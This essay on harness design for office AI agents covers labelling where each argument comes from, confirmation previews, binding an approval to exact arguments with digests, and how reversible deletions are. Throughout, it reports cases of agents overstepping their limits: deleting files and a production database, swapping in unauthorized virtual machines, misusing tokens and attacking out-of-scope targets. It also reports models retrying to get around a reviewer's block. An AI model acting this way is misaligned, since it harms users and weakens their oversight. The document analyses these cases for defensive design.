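4. Trace each value to its source and label it. A value that could take two labels gets the weaker one, and a value with no traceable source counts as inferred.
5. Compare the labels with what the tier requires.

The third step matters most for deletions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases after its release. The model was running with full access and outside an isolated environment. It tried to change the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory and accidentally wiped the directory. A reviewer who saw only the variable's name in the command could easily have assumed that it pointed to a temporary folder.

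The table below lists the labels that let a call proceed to its tier's ordinary control. In the send, delete and admin tiers, the principal still has to confirm the call.

| Tier | Labels that suffice | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Any, within the task | A web address from third-party text that carries the user's data belongs in the send tier |
| Draft | Any | The draft marks inferred and third-party values |
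| Send | Recipient stated or looked up; content with any label, if the preview shows it | The user picks an inferred recipient from a list, and personally enters or selects one that comes from third-party text |
| Delete | Every target stated or looked up | The agent lists the candidates and the user chooses |
| Admin | The person, the resource and the level of access all stated; lookup only to find the identifier of something the user named | The agent stops and asks |

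OpenAI's guide forbids agents to infer, guess or fabricate sensitive data and allows only values that the user provided or explicitly authorized. OpenAI counts contact information as sensitive, so an agent that guesses a recipient's email address breaks this rule even before it sends anything. Read literally, the rule might also forbid looking up an address in the user's own contacts, although a user who writes "email Sam" presumably expects the agent to do so.

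The agent shouldn't assign its own labels, because an agent that has mistaken a guess for a fact will label it as a fact. Ordinary software can do part of the labeling by searching the user's messages for the value and repeating a lookup to count the matches. A text search can disprove the label "stated" but can't prove it, since "don't email Sam" also contains Sam's name. A lookup can also mislead, because some mail programs automatically add every correspondent to the address book, so a stranger who writes under the name Alex could become a match. Such an address book fails the test that outsiders cannot edit the record.

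Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer so that planted text can't reach it. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer therefore can't tell whether the identifier came from a search or the agent invented it, a limitation Anthropic accepts. A harness that stores each value's source separately from the surrounding text could partly avoid this problem by showing the reviewer that the identifier came from a job list, without showing it the list.

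### "Tell Alex"

Here are the labels for the message that Priya's agent wants to send.

| Argument | The agent's value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Send a message | Stated, in the word "tell" |
| Channel | Email | Inferred |
| Recipient | Alex Chen | Inferred, because two contacts match |
| Copied recipients | Everyone on the Harlow thread | Inferred |
| Date | 14 May | Third-party, from Harlow's email |
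| Wording | Three polite sentences | Inferred |

The recipient's label stops the call. If Priya knew only one Alex, the address would count as looked up and the message could go straight to a preview. Because she knows two, the agent needs a short answer from her about which one she means. She may mean Chen, since only Chen works at Harlow, but "we accept the new date" could equally be news for the finance team. A reply meant for Moreno but sent to Chen could tell the other side something Priya had planned to say later.

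The date is different because Harlow's own email is the right source for what Harlow proposed. The agent can put 14 May in the message and show Priya where it found the date. If Harlow proposed one date on Monday and another on Thursday, "the new date" is ambiguous, and Priya has to say which date she accepts.

### "Clear out the old drafts"

Almost nothing in this request is stated clearly. "Clear out" and "old" are vague, and "drafts" could mean contract versions on the shared drive or unsent messages in Priya's mailbox. The agent can look up only the owner of each file, which the drive records, and some of the drafts are listed as her colleague's.

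The agent therefore lists the files with their dates and owners and asks Priya what to do with hers. If she answers "trash the five from March", every argument of the delete call is something she stated or the agent looked up. The agent leaves her colleague's drafts out of the call unless she names them, and even then, whether she may delete them should depend on the drive's rules.

The cases from Anthropic's incident log involve the same kinds of gap. In "cancel my job", the user stated the operation, and the word "my" gave the agent a way to check the target. If the cluster lists one job under that user's account, the agent can look up the target. Instead, the agent inferred it from a similarity of name. With "clean up old branches", the agent inferred the cutoff, the location and the pattern that selected the branches. Under Anthropic's written criteria for the reviewer, the nearly identical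 request "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch delete.

An agent can also act outside a precise request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, though at low absolute rates. OpenAI found one example while simulating internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version. A user had authorized the deletion of three remote virtual machines, named 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

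The user's request contained everything a delete call needs. When the search failed, the agent replaced the three values the user had stated with three it had inferred, which the user's permission did not cover. Even the simple text search would have caught this substitution, because the names of the new machines did not appear in the user's authorization.

### Implied authority

The strongest argument against such a strict rule is that delegation depends on inference. An assistant who needs explicit approval for every choice saves little time, and human agents don't work that way. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is an influential summary of American agency law. Under section 2.02, an agent's authority covers the acts the principal named and any acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.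 For example, someone told to post a parcel may buy the stamps. On this view, Priya's agent has implied authority to work out which Alex she meant.

The objection holds for how the agent carries out a task. Priya's agent has to choose search terms, open files, pick a format and decide how to greet the recipient, and she would be annoyed to hear about any of it. The objection is much weaker when the agent infers who will receive something, lose something or gain access. A wrong search term wastes a few seconds, but sending something to the wrong person involves someone who never agreed to the risk, and Priya may have to answer for the result.

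The legal standard also gives only limited support to guessing. It protects an agent's reasonable understanding, and guessing which of two people the user meant is hard to call reasonable when a short question would settle it. Under the Restatement's definition of agency, which Zhang and colleagues quote, the agent represents the principal and is also subject to the principal's control. Courts usually apply these rules after the agent has acted, to decide who is bound or who pays. A harness has to decide before the agent acts, when it is still easy to ask the user.

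Separating means from affected people does not settle every case, because some means are themselves a problem. In one of OpenAI's simulations of work inside the company, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret token from its settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Reading the messages served the authorized task, and nobody received or lost anything, but the user had not given Astra that access. An agent's implied authority to choose means therefore has to stop at the access the principal provided for the task.

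The content of a message is also hard to classify as permitted or not. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the performance dates from a set of show records. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator judged that the extra fields exceeded the user's permission, while the AI model that graded the run classified them as ordinary context. They agreed on what the AI agent had sent and disagreed only about what the request covered.

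OpenAI describes Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. This permits more than a rule about affected people, since an agent could send a harmless reminder to a guessed recipient. But it also depends on the agent's judgment of what is harmless, and agents make some of their worst mistakes about that. OpenAI's approach is better for reads and drafts because it avoids pointless questions.

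People also disagree about whether an overstep matters if it does no damage. Zhang and colleagues hold that it does, because it weakens the user's control and the trust that delegation depends on. Someone who cares only about results could reply that Emily's agent saved her a few clicks, but she had to check her mailbox to know that, and she will probably check again next time.

### How often agents exceed their permission

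Severe oversteps appear to be rare in ordinary work but common in tests that create pressure to overstep. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new final turn for every conversation, with another model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged milder misbehavior, which OpenAI says is most often something like overstated confidence, in 13.62% and 19.46% of turns, respectively. OpenAI cautions against treating these rates as a measure of safety elsewhere.

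Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents stay within what the user has permitted. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and developed them into 286 tasks in ten areas of work and private life. For each task they wrote down the instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which actions lay outside it. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but has not asked it to post there. Agents were technically able to take forbidden actions but always had a permitted way to finish. The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total.

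Agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 in its worst. Among runs where the agent completed the task, 19.1% also contained a forbidden action. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort).

The researchers compared attacks with everyday pressure using 87 pairs of tasks, where the tasks in each pair differed in what pushed the agent to overstep. Agents exceeded their permission in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and in 23.5% of runs with an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut. Defences against prompt injection will therefore miss a large share of the cases in which agents exceed their permission.

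Every task in the test contains a pressure taken from or modelled on a real failure, so the overall rate doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. But the rate may be too low in another respect, because the test counts only the forbidden actions that the researchers listed in advance. An AI model judged the runs, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100.

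Two benchmarks for coding agents contain only harmless requests. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios designed to draw out unrequested actions, found them in 19.51% of tasks. In one scenario, the requested task was only a database migration, but all four of the agents shown leaked production credentials. The 19.51% rate is probably close to the 19.2% by coincidence, because the researchers built their tasks so differently.

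In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Code on paired scenarios, with and without a sentence in the prompt declaring what the user had authorized. It took unrequested actions in 17.1% of scenarios without the sentence and in none with it. Removing the sentence also raised the rate on every base model that the agents shared, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points. A benchmark that states the limits may therefore measure only whether an agent can follow stated limits. The result also gives users a practical reason to write the limits down.

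Harnesses may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same benchmark as covering 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and reports substantially higher rates for Claude Code and two similar products than for OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenHands and found that rates ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7% across their three harnesses.

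OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their authorized scope in computer security tasks. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into a designated target and retrieve a hidden string called a flag, and planted a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the unauthorized target in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% in an updated version of the test, with Astra at zero in both.

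OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards and acknowledges that a zero on two planted services doesn't show that Astra respects boundaries elsewhere. Astra did attack outside targets in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions for a difficult exercise did not mention whether internet access was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. As with Claude Code, adding one written limit prevented most of the oversteps. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not know how much this affected Astra's behavior.

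The most relevant figures for office work come from OpenAI's tests in simulated email, messaging, browsing and sales applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is prompt text specifying when the model should stop for approval.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
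|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths but its unauthorized messages by only about a third. This may be because a payment usually involves a checkout screen, whereas an agent can send a message in the middle of almost any task. OpenAI gave Sol 0.99 out of 1 for high-stakes communication in a separate test of whether models ask for confirmation. A model can evidently do well when the need to ask is clear and still send messages it shouldn't when the request is ambiguous.

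In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing went out of scope 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association held after adjustment for model, harness, effort and type of task, but the researchers do not claim that asking caused the difference. The user in these tests was a language model that always answered, had exact information about which actions to refuse and was not subject to fatigue. Real users may be away, change their minds or approve whatever the agent proposes.

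## Previewing and confirming an action before it runs

Priya's agent has written an email accepting Harlow's new date, and the send tier requires her to confirm it before it goes out. The harness can hold the tool call until she approves its exact contents. This is more reliable than having the agent ask "Shall I send it?" in the chat, where the model controls whether the question appears, how it is worded and how her answer is interpreted, and nothing ties her "yes" to the tool call that follows.

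### The steps of a confirmation

UT Austin teaches a procedure in which an agent prepares an exact action and a person releases it. For an office assistant, it works like this:

1. The agent makes a tool call. The harness works out the full effect, including copied recipients and any defaults the service will add.
2. The harness freezes the arguments by storing them where the agent can't change them.
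3. Ordinary software builds a preview from the frozen arguments and shows it to the person.
4. The person approves, edits or refuses.
5. The harness checks that the arguments and the relevant circumstances are still the same.
6. The action runs once.
7. The harness keeps a receipt.

UT Austin calls the prepared action an intent. In its example, an intent to publish a make-up quiz names the course, the quiz, the one student who will take it, the opening and closing times and the exact questions. It also lists the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. "Fix grades and notify everyone" is a goal rather than an intent. An agent that starts on it with full credentials chooses the students, scores and recipients as it works, so nobody can approve them beforehand.

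The harness has to build the preview from the call's arguments because a model can describe one action and request another. Priya's agent might write "I'll let Alex know we accept" while its call also copies six people. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that a review request contain a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the steps so far. The reasoning can help a reviewer who hasn't followed the task, but it is also the kind of persuasive prose that Anthropic withholds from its automated reviewer. The harness should therefore keep it separate from the frozen values and label it as the agent's account. Outsiders may be able to manipulate the text of an approval request, so the harness should never let untrusted content control how the request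 looks.

Agents that operate a screen make this step harder. The arguments of a click are two coordinates, so Priya can't learn anything about the email from them. In OpenAI's basic loop, the model can also return several actions at once, and the harness runs them all before it takes the next screenshot. If the batch types an address and a message and then clicks "Send", a harness that checks only between batches will check too late to stop the email. Developers can avoid both problems by giving the agent a dedicated email tool and blocking the "Send" button in the browser.

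If Priya corrects a word in the preview and presses "Send", she has approved the corrected text, so the harness freezes the version on her screen. If she instead asks the agent for a warmer tone, the agent writes new text and she needs a new preview.

A refusal should also cover near-copies of the refused action. OpenAI tested how its models behave after an automated reviewer blocks a command and tells them not to try anything similar. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra never did. Not every model behaves like Astra, so the harness should show Priya any earlier refusal when the agent proposes nearly the same email again.

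### Binding an approval to one action

The harness can use a digest to check that the action about to run is the one the person approved. A digest is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from data of any length. With SHA-256, the algorithm in UT Austin's example, the digest is 64 characters long, and changing one letter of an email produces a different digest. When Priya approves the action, the harness records the digest H(a) of its frozen arguments a. Just before execution, it computes H(a′) from the arguments a′ of the call about to run and refuses the call unless H(a′) = H(a).

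The digest protects only what goes into it. For an email, it has to cover the sending account, every recipient, the subject, the full text and the attachments. The harness must include the contents of each attachment, because a file's name stays the same when someone edits it. The digest can't fully bind a link to a shared document, because the document's owner can rewrite it even after the email arrives. Group addresses cause a similar problem when somebody joins the group after the approval, so UT Austin's final check compares the individual people the message will reach.

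In UT Austin's example, the approval also records who gave it, when they gave it and when it expires, 15 minutes later. It contains a nonce, a random value that the system accepts only once.

Suppose the harness recorded only that Priya had approved "the email to Alex". A new message from Harlow arrives just after she approves, and the agent adds a sentence agreeing to an earlier payment date. The harness finds her approval and sends the revised text. If the harness had recorded a digest of the text she approved, the revised text would not match it, and Priya would get a new preview.

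The digest doesn't prevent a repeated send. The mail service may deliver the message but lose its connection to the harness before it can report success. If the harness then retries with identical arguments, Alex receives two acceptances. A nonce prevents the second send because the first attempt used it up. But if the connection drops before the service receives anything, Priya's approval is used up and the email is still unsent. The harness should check her sent folder for the message before requesting her approval again.

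The reasons for an action may change even if the action stays the same. Harlow could withdraw its proposal while Priya is at lunch. The harness can guard against this by making "no newer message from Harlow in this thread" a precondition and checking it again before sending. If a precondition fails, UT Austin wants the system to stop, give the reason, capture the current state and propose a new intent. Expiry deals with changes that nobody thought to list, including a change of mind. The 15-minute limit comes from a teaching example and was not measured to be optimal. A shorter limit would lead to more repeated prompts, and a longer one would give circumstances more time to change.

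UT Austin asks its students what should happen if one score changes after a teacher has approved grades for 120 students. If the approval is tied to a digest of the whole score file, it lapses for all 120. A separate digest for each student would let the other 119 grades go out, but one student would have to wait while the rest of the class had their results. A single digest seems better here. The system can highlight the changed score in the new preview, so the teacher doesn't have to check the other 119 again.

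European payment law has a similar rule, known as dynamic linking. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which contains the technical standards for the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank must show the payer the amount and the payee of a remote electronic payment. The authentication code is specific to both, works only once and becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch of payments, the code is tied to the total amount and the named payees. The amount and payee are enough to define a payment, but an email can't be summarized so briefly. A single added sentence can turn an acceptance into a concession, so the digest has to cover every word.

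### What the receipt records

A receipt lets the person check what happened without relying on the agent. After the Replit agent erased the live database, it told the user that recovery was impossible, and its own account was the only record. In UT Austin's design, the system records the intent and predicted effects before execution; the approver, the nonce and the repeated checks during it; and the observed effects afterwards. The receipt also contains the identifiers that the outside service assigned, so Priya can use the mail service's identifier for her message to find the email and compare it with what she approved.

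AWS adds the reviewer's reasons to the log. That makes sense for a company that has to justify its decisions to auditors, but asking Priya why she is sending a three-sentence email would waste her time.

Receipts also help people trace an action to the user and challenge it later. Surapani and colleagues want agents' actions to be traceable to the user, open to challenge, and limited to what the user delegated. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. A receipt can't keep an action within its limits, because the harness completes the receipt after the action has run.

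### When to ask, and what to combine

OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and to ask immediately before the risky action. At the start of Priya's task, there is no address or text yet, so she could approve only a goal. An early prompt may also concern an action that never happens. For example, Priya might approve a message about the new date before the agent discovers that she has already sent one.

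Asking for approval only once the email is finished can delay it, because Priya may have left her desk by then. The agent can reduce the delay by asking questions about the task as soon as they come up. For example, it should ask whether she means Alex Chen or Alex Moreno before drafting, because the answer affects what it should write. Her answer settles the recipient, but she still needs to approve the email once it's written.

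The agent should ask for confirmation earlier when sensitive data is involved, because typing the data into a form can already transmit it. If a courier's website asks for Priya's home address and phone number, the agent should ask her before typing either one. OpenAI wants the request to explain what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why. If the form is short and the agent already has every value, Priya can approve the typing and the submission together.

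OpenAI also recommends combining several risky actions in one confirmation if they are imminent and well defined, and leaving out future steps that are still unclear. A practical test is whether the harness can fix every argument now. Priya could approve the acceptance email and a calendar invitation for 14 May together, because their text, guests and times are already fixed. That confirmation could not also cover "deal with Alex's reply", because nobody knows what Alex will write.

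The harness should give each action in a group its own digest, so that Priya can approve the email and refuse the invitation. It should also run the actions in the order she saw and stop if one fails. If the email bounces, an invitation that mentions it will confuse the guests. Groups have to stay small enough to read, since a user will approve a list of 40 emails with one click without reading them all.

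### When nobody answers

An unanswered prompt counts as a refusal. UT Austin forbids treating an operator's unavailability as implied permission, and the rule matters most when an agent works overnight or on a schedule. The harness still needs a timeout, because an agent that waits forever leaves its task unfinished without telling anyone. AWS lists the lack of a timeout as a common mistake and recommends either passing an expired request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

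The safe default for an email is to leave it in the drafts folder and tell the principal. A second reviewer can confirm an action if they have the authority to make the decision, as in a company where several people may approve refunds. Priya's colleague can't accept a contract date for her just because he is online.

The prompt also needs its own time limit, separate from the approval's. An approval expires 15 minutes after Priya gives it, but the prompt may have been on her screen for hours before she approves. Before running the action, the harness has to check the preconditions against what she saw in the prompt, not against what was true when she approved.

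The harness can reach an absent user by sending the request to another device. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a blog post from a company that sells login and authorization software, describes how to do this with a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent sends a request to an authorization server, which contacts the user by push notification, email or text message. The server then sends the user's decision to the agent, and the action runs only if the user approved it. The agent can work on other things while it waits, which saves time but also makes changes between preview and execution more likely.

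Asking for approval on a separate device is safer when the agent operates a screen. The agent may be able to click an approval button on the desktop it controls, but it can't reach one on Priya's phone. The disadvantage is the phone's small screen. The approval message in Auth0's sample code is "Do you want to call example?" followed by one value from the tool call. Software writes this message from the arguments, as it should, but one value is not enough to preview an email. The sample also requests permission for trading in general. If the service checks only that permission, approval of one trade could cover a different one, so the harness still has to compare digests.

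OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes another way to deal with absent users. A feature called Watch Mode paused OpenAI's browsing agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation while the agent was working in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account. Watch Mode makes users more likely to notice a mistake as it happens. It doesn't replace confirmation, because a user can have the window open without agreeing to the next click.

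### The preview of Priya's email

The agent's email includes a recipient, copied people and a date that Priya didn't specify, and she needs to be able to spot these additions quickly.

| Field | What the preview shows | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| From | Priya's work account | The agent may have access to more than one account |
| To | "Which Alex?" Alex Chen at Harlow, marked as the agent's guess, or Alex Moreno in finance; neither selected | Her request matches two contacts |
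| Copy to | Each person on the thread by name and organisation, none selected | She didn't ask to copy anyone |
| Subject | The full subject line | It may reveal more than the message does |
| Message | The complete text, with "14 May" marked and linked to the sentence in Harlow's email | The date came from someone else's text |
| Earlier messages | The quoted thread, with an option to remove it | A reply can carry internal comments to new readers |
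| Attachments | None | She can see that the contract isn't going out |
| Effect | "Sends now. You can't take it back once it arrives." | She knows that this is the last chance to change it |
| Buttons | "Send to Alex Chen" (after she selects him), "Edit", "Don't send" | The button names the person who will receive the email |

The harness keeps the send button inactive until Priya chooses which Alex should receive the message. If it selected Chen in advance, she could approve the choice without noticing that it was a guess. The agent can still list Chen first and give its reason. The draft thanks a client for proposing the date, so if she chooses Moreno, the agent rewrites it for a colleague and Priya sees a new preview.

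The preview needs to mark only the doubtful values. If it also highlighted the greeting, the sign-off and the font, Priya would have trouble finding the date. The agent also chose the wording, but she can judge that by reading it.

If the box said only "Allow this action?" above two buttons, Priya would have to remember what the agent was doing and guess what it had put in the call. She would probably approve, because sending an email would seem reasonable at that point. Naming the tool ("Allow send_email?") would barely help. A digest wouldn't help either, because it would only let the harness ensure that Chen received the exact message Priya had approved without seeing.

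OpenAI, AWS and UT Austin all recommend detailed previews, but none of them reports an experiment on whether people catch more mistakes that way. The argument for including details is that people can't notice a wrong recipient if the preview doesn't show the recipient. They may still overlook the mistake when it does.

### Does an explicit request still need confirmation?

If Priya types "send 'running late' to Maya", she has specified the action, the message and the recipient. The agent has almost nothing left to decide, so a preview would mostly repeat her request.

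Published guidance doesn't settle whether an agent should ask for confirmation before sending a message that the user has just typed. OpenAI's guide is inconsistent, because its sample instructions allow an exception that its list doesn't. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the policy that OpenAI gives its current models requires approval before "certain communications", which suggests that others can be sent without it. UT Austin requires a person to approve the exact effect of an email, but its rule is for unattended software, where nobody has just typed the message.

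One reason to ask Priya before sending is that her request leaves details open. She may know two Mayas, or the agent may post the message in a group chat that Maya belongs to. If she dictated the request, the software may have misheard "Mia" as "Maya". The agent may also change her text to "So sorry, running about 20 minutes late!", which makes a promise she didn't make. Confirming takes a second or two, and a message to the wrong person can't be recalled. Always asking is also easier to build and test than a rule with exceptions, and users soon learn what to expect.

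However, Priya has already made the decision that a confirmation would ask her to make. She may be driving, and a message about being late becomes less useful while it waits for her to confirm it. Pointless prompts may also make people pay less attention to the important ones. OpenAI treats excessive asking as a fault. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its tests for deceptive behavior, because earlier research had found this behavior in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Those tests cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so they don't show that a prompt before sending is unnecessary.

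Much of the disagreement disappears if ordinary software, not the model, checks whether the request is complete. The harness can check that the outgoing text matches the words Priya put in quotation marks, that "Maya" matches exactly one contact whom she has written to before, and that the call adds no other recipients or attachments. If every check passes, Priya has already written what the preview would have shown, and her approval is bound to those exact values, as it would be if she had clicked to confirm.

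Confirmation should remain the default for sending, but a product can offer this narrow exception for short, informal messages. It wouldn't cover "tell Maya I'm running late", because the agent would write the text. It also shouldn't cover "send 'I accept' to Maya" if Maya is the other party to a contract, since a misheard name or a hasty sentence would then do far more harm than a second's delay to confirm. Similarly, European payment rules let banks skip strong authentication for small amounts and for payees on the customer's own trusted list.

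### How reliably models ask

Many products still depend on the model to recognize when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI measured this in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which it had trained to ask before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate because the test counted many correct cases as failures. Two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. On critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked 100% of the time before changing permissions and before financial transactions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages.

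This measure, called recall, doesn't penalize needless questions. A model that asked before every click would score 100% and be unusable.

Before GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a written policy instead, which OpenAI supplies in the system message and developers can adapt for their own products. OpenAI can correct this policy without retraining the model, but a developer can also write a bad one. OpenAI introduced a new version of the confirmation test at the same time, so later scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four models, with 1.00 as the best possible score.

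| Model | General | High-stakes messages | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The models do best where a mistake would do the most harm, as they should. But the score for the general category, which covers most office work, hasn't improved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. If a score of 0.94 means that the model handles 94% of cases correctly, and if its errors are independent, it has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of making at least one error in ten cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases the test contains, so the drop from 1.00 to 0.98 for high-stakes messages may be noise.

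Models that score well on this test can still send unapproved messages when a request is ambiguous. In OpenAI's simulated office applications, adding a confirmation policy reduced unauthorized messages from 15.6% to 7.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 10.6% to 6.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the two smaller models in the GPT-5.6 family. Astra's rate was much lower but also didn't fall to zero. A harness that holds every call to the email tool doesn't depend on the model to recognize that the policy applies.

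## Deleting and other actions that are hard to undo

After Priya decides who gets the email, her agent turns to the old contract drafts. Tying her approval to exact arguments ensures the harness deletes only the files she saw, but she may still approve the wrong ones. The harm from that mistake depends mostly on whether anyone can reverse it.

### Four degrees of reversibility

| Degree | Examples | What remains after someone corrects the mistake |
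|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | An edit to a document that keeps every earlier version | Nothing |
| Reversible for a limited time | A file in the trash; an email that the mail program holds briefly before sending | Nothing, if someone notices in time |
| Compensable | A wrong payment, then a refund; a wrong email, then a correction | The original effect, plus something that offsets part of it |
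| Irreversible | A purge of the only copy; a password sent to an outsider | The whole loss |

How reversible a command is can depend on the state of the system. Ou (2026), in *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight*, points out that deleting a file from a git repository is reversible, because git keeps a history of the project, while deleting it from an S3 storage bucket without versioning is not. But git can restore only what someone has committed, meaning saved to that history, so it has no copy of a file that was never committed. If Priya commits a file on Monday, rewrites it on Tuesday and deletes it before committing again, git can restore only Monday's text.

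The harness therefore has to check, just before the call runs, whether another copy of the target exists that the call would leave intact. A call that affects a group of files is only as reversible as its least recoverable file. If four of five drafts have a saved version and the fifth doesn't, the call is irreversible.

Ou classes emails and support tickets as "soft-reversible" and would let people review them in batches. That works for a ticket that someone can reopen, but once the recipient has read an email, the sender can at best compensate for its effects.

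### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The small company's software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

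The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a delete command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to control the service. The deletion took nine seconds.

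Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but Railway's token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane maintains that Railway had no scoped tokens.

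Railway's API checked the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, the company would have kept it for 48 hours. A Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, in the help forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. Deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, the employee wrote, and the recovery window applies only to deletions through the dashboard.

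Crane believed the backups were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. The newest copy he could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday renters arrived at his clients' counters and the clients had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who hadn't set up backups. Abdelwahab says that the API call had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway recovered all the data, but he doesn't specify which copy the company used. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and the Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

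So the data wasn't permanently lost, although Crane had first reported that it was. But he couldn't know that for three days, and the recovery didn't help the renters who had arrived on Saturday. A deletion can cause irreversible harm even when all the data can be restored.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those made through the API, and also delays the deletion of backups. With these delays, PocketOS would have had a short outage instead of a frantic weekend, provided that somebody found the option to undo the deletion.

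### Asking first or allowing undo

A long-standing argument in interface design is that undo works better than warnings. A warning appears before people have any reason to think something is wrong. They usually do want to delete the file, so they learn to click "yes" without reading. Undo takes no time when the deletion was correct, and it's available when the person discovers a mistake.

A simple calculation shows when this argument holds. Let p be the chance that a deletion is wrong, L the loss if the mistake stands, and c the cost of answering one prompt. The person catches a share q of mistakes at the prompt. If there is no prompt but there is an undo, they notice a share r of mistakes in time, and each repair costs u. The expected costs per deletion are:

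- Asking first, with no undo: c + p(1 − q)L
- Undo, with no prompt: p[ru + (1 − r)L]

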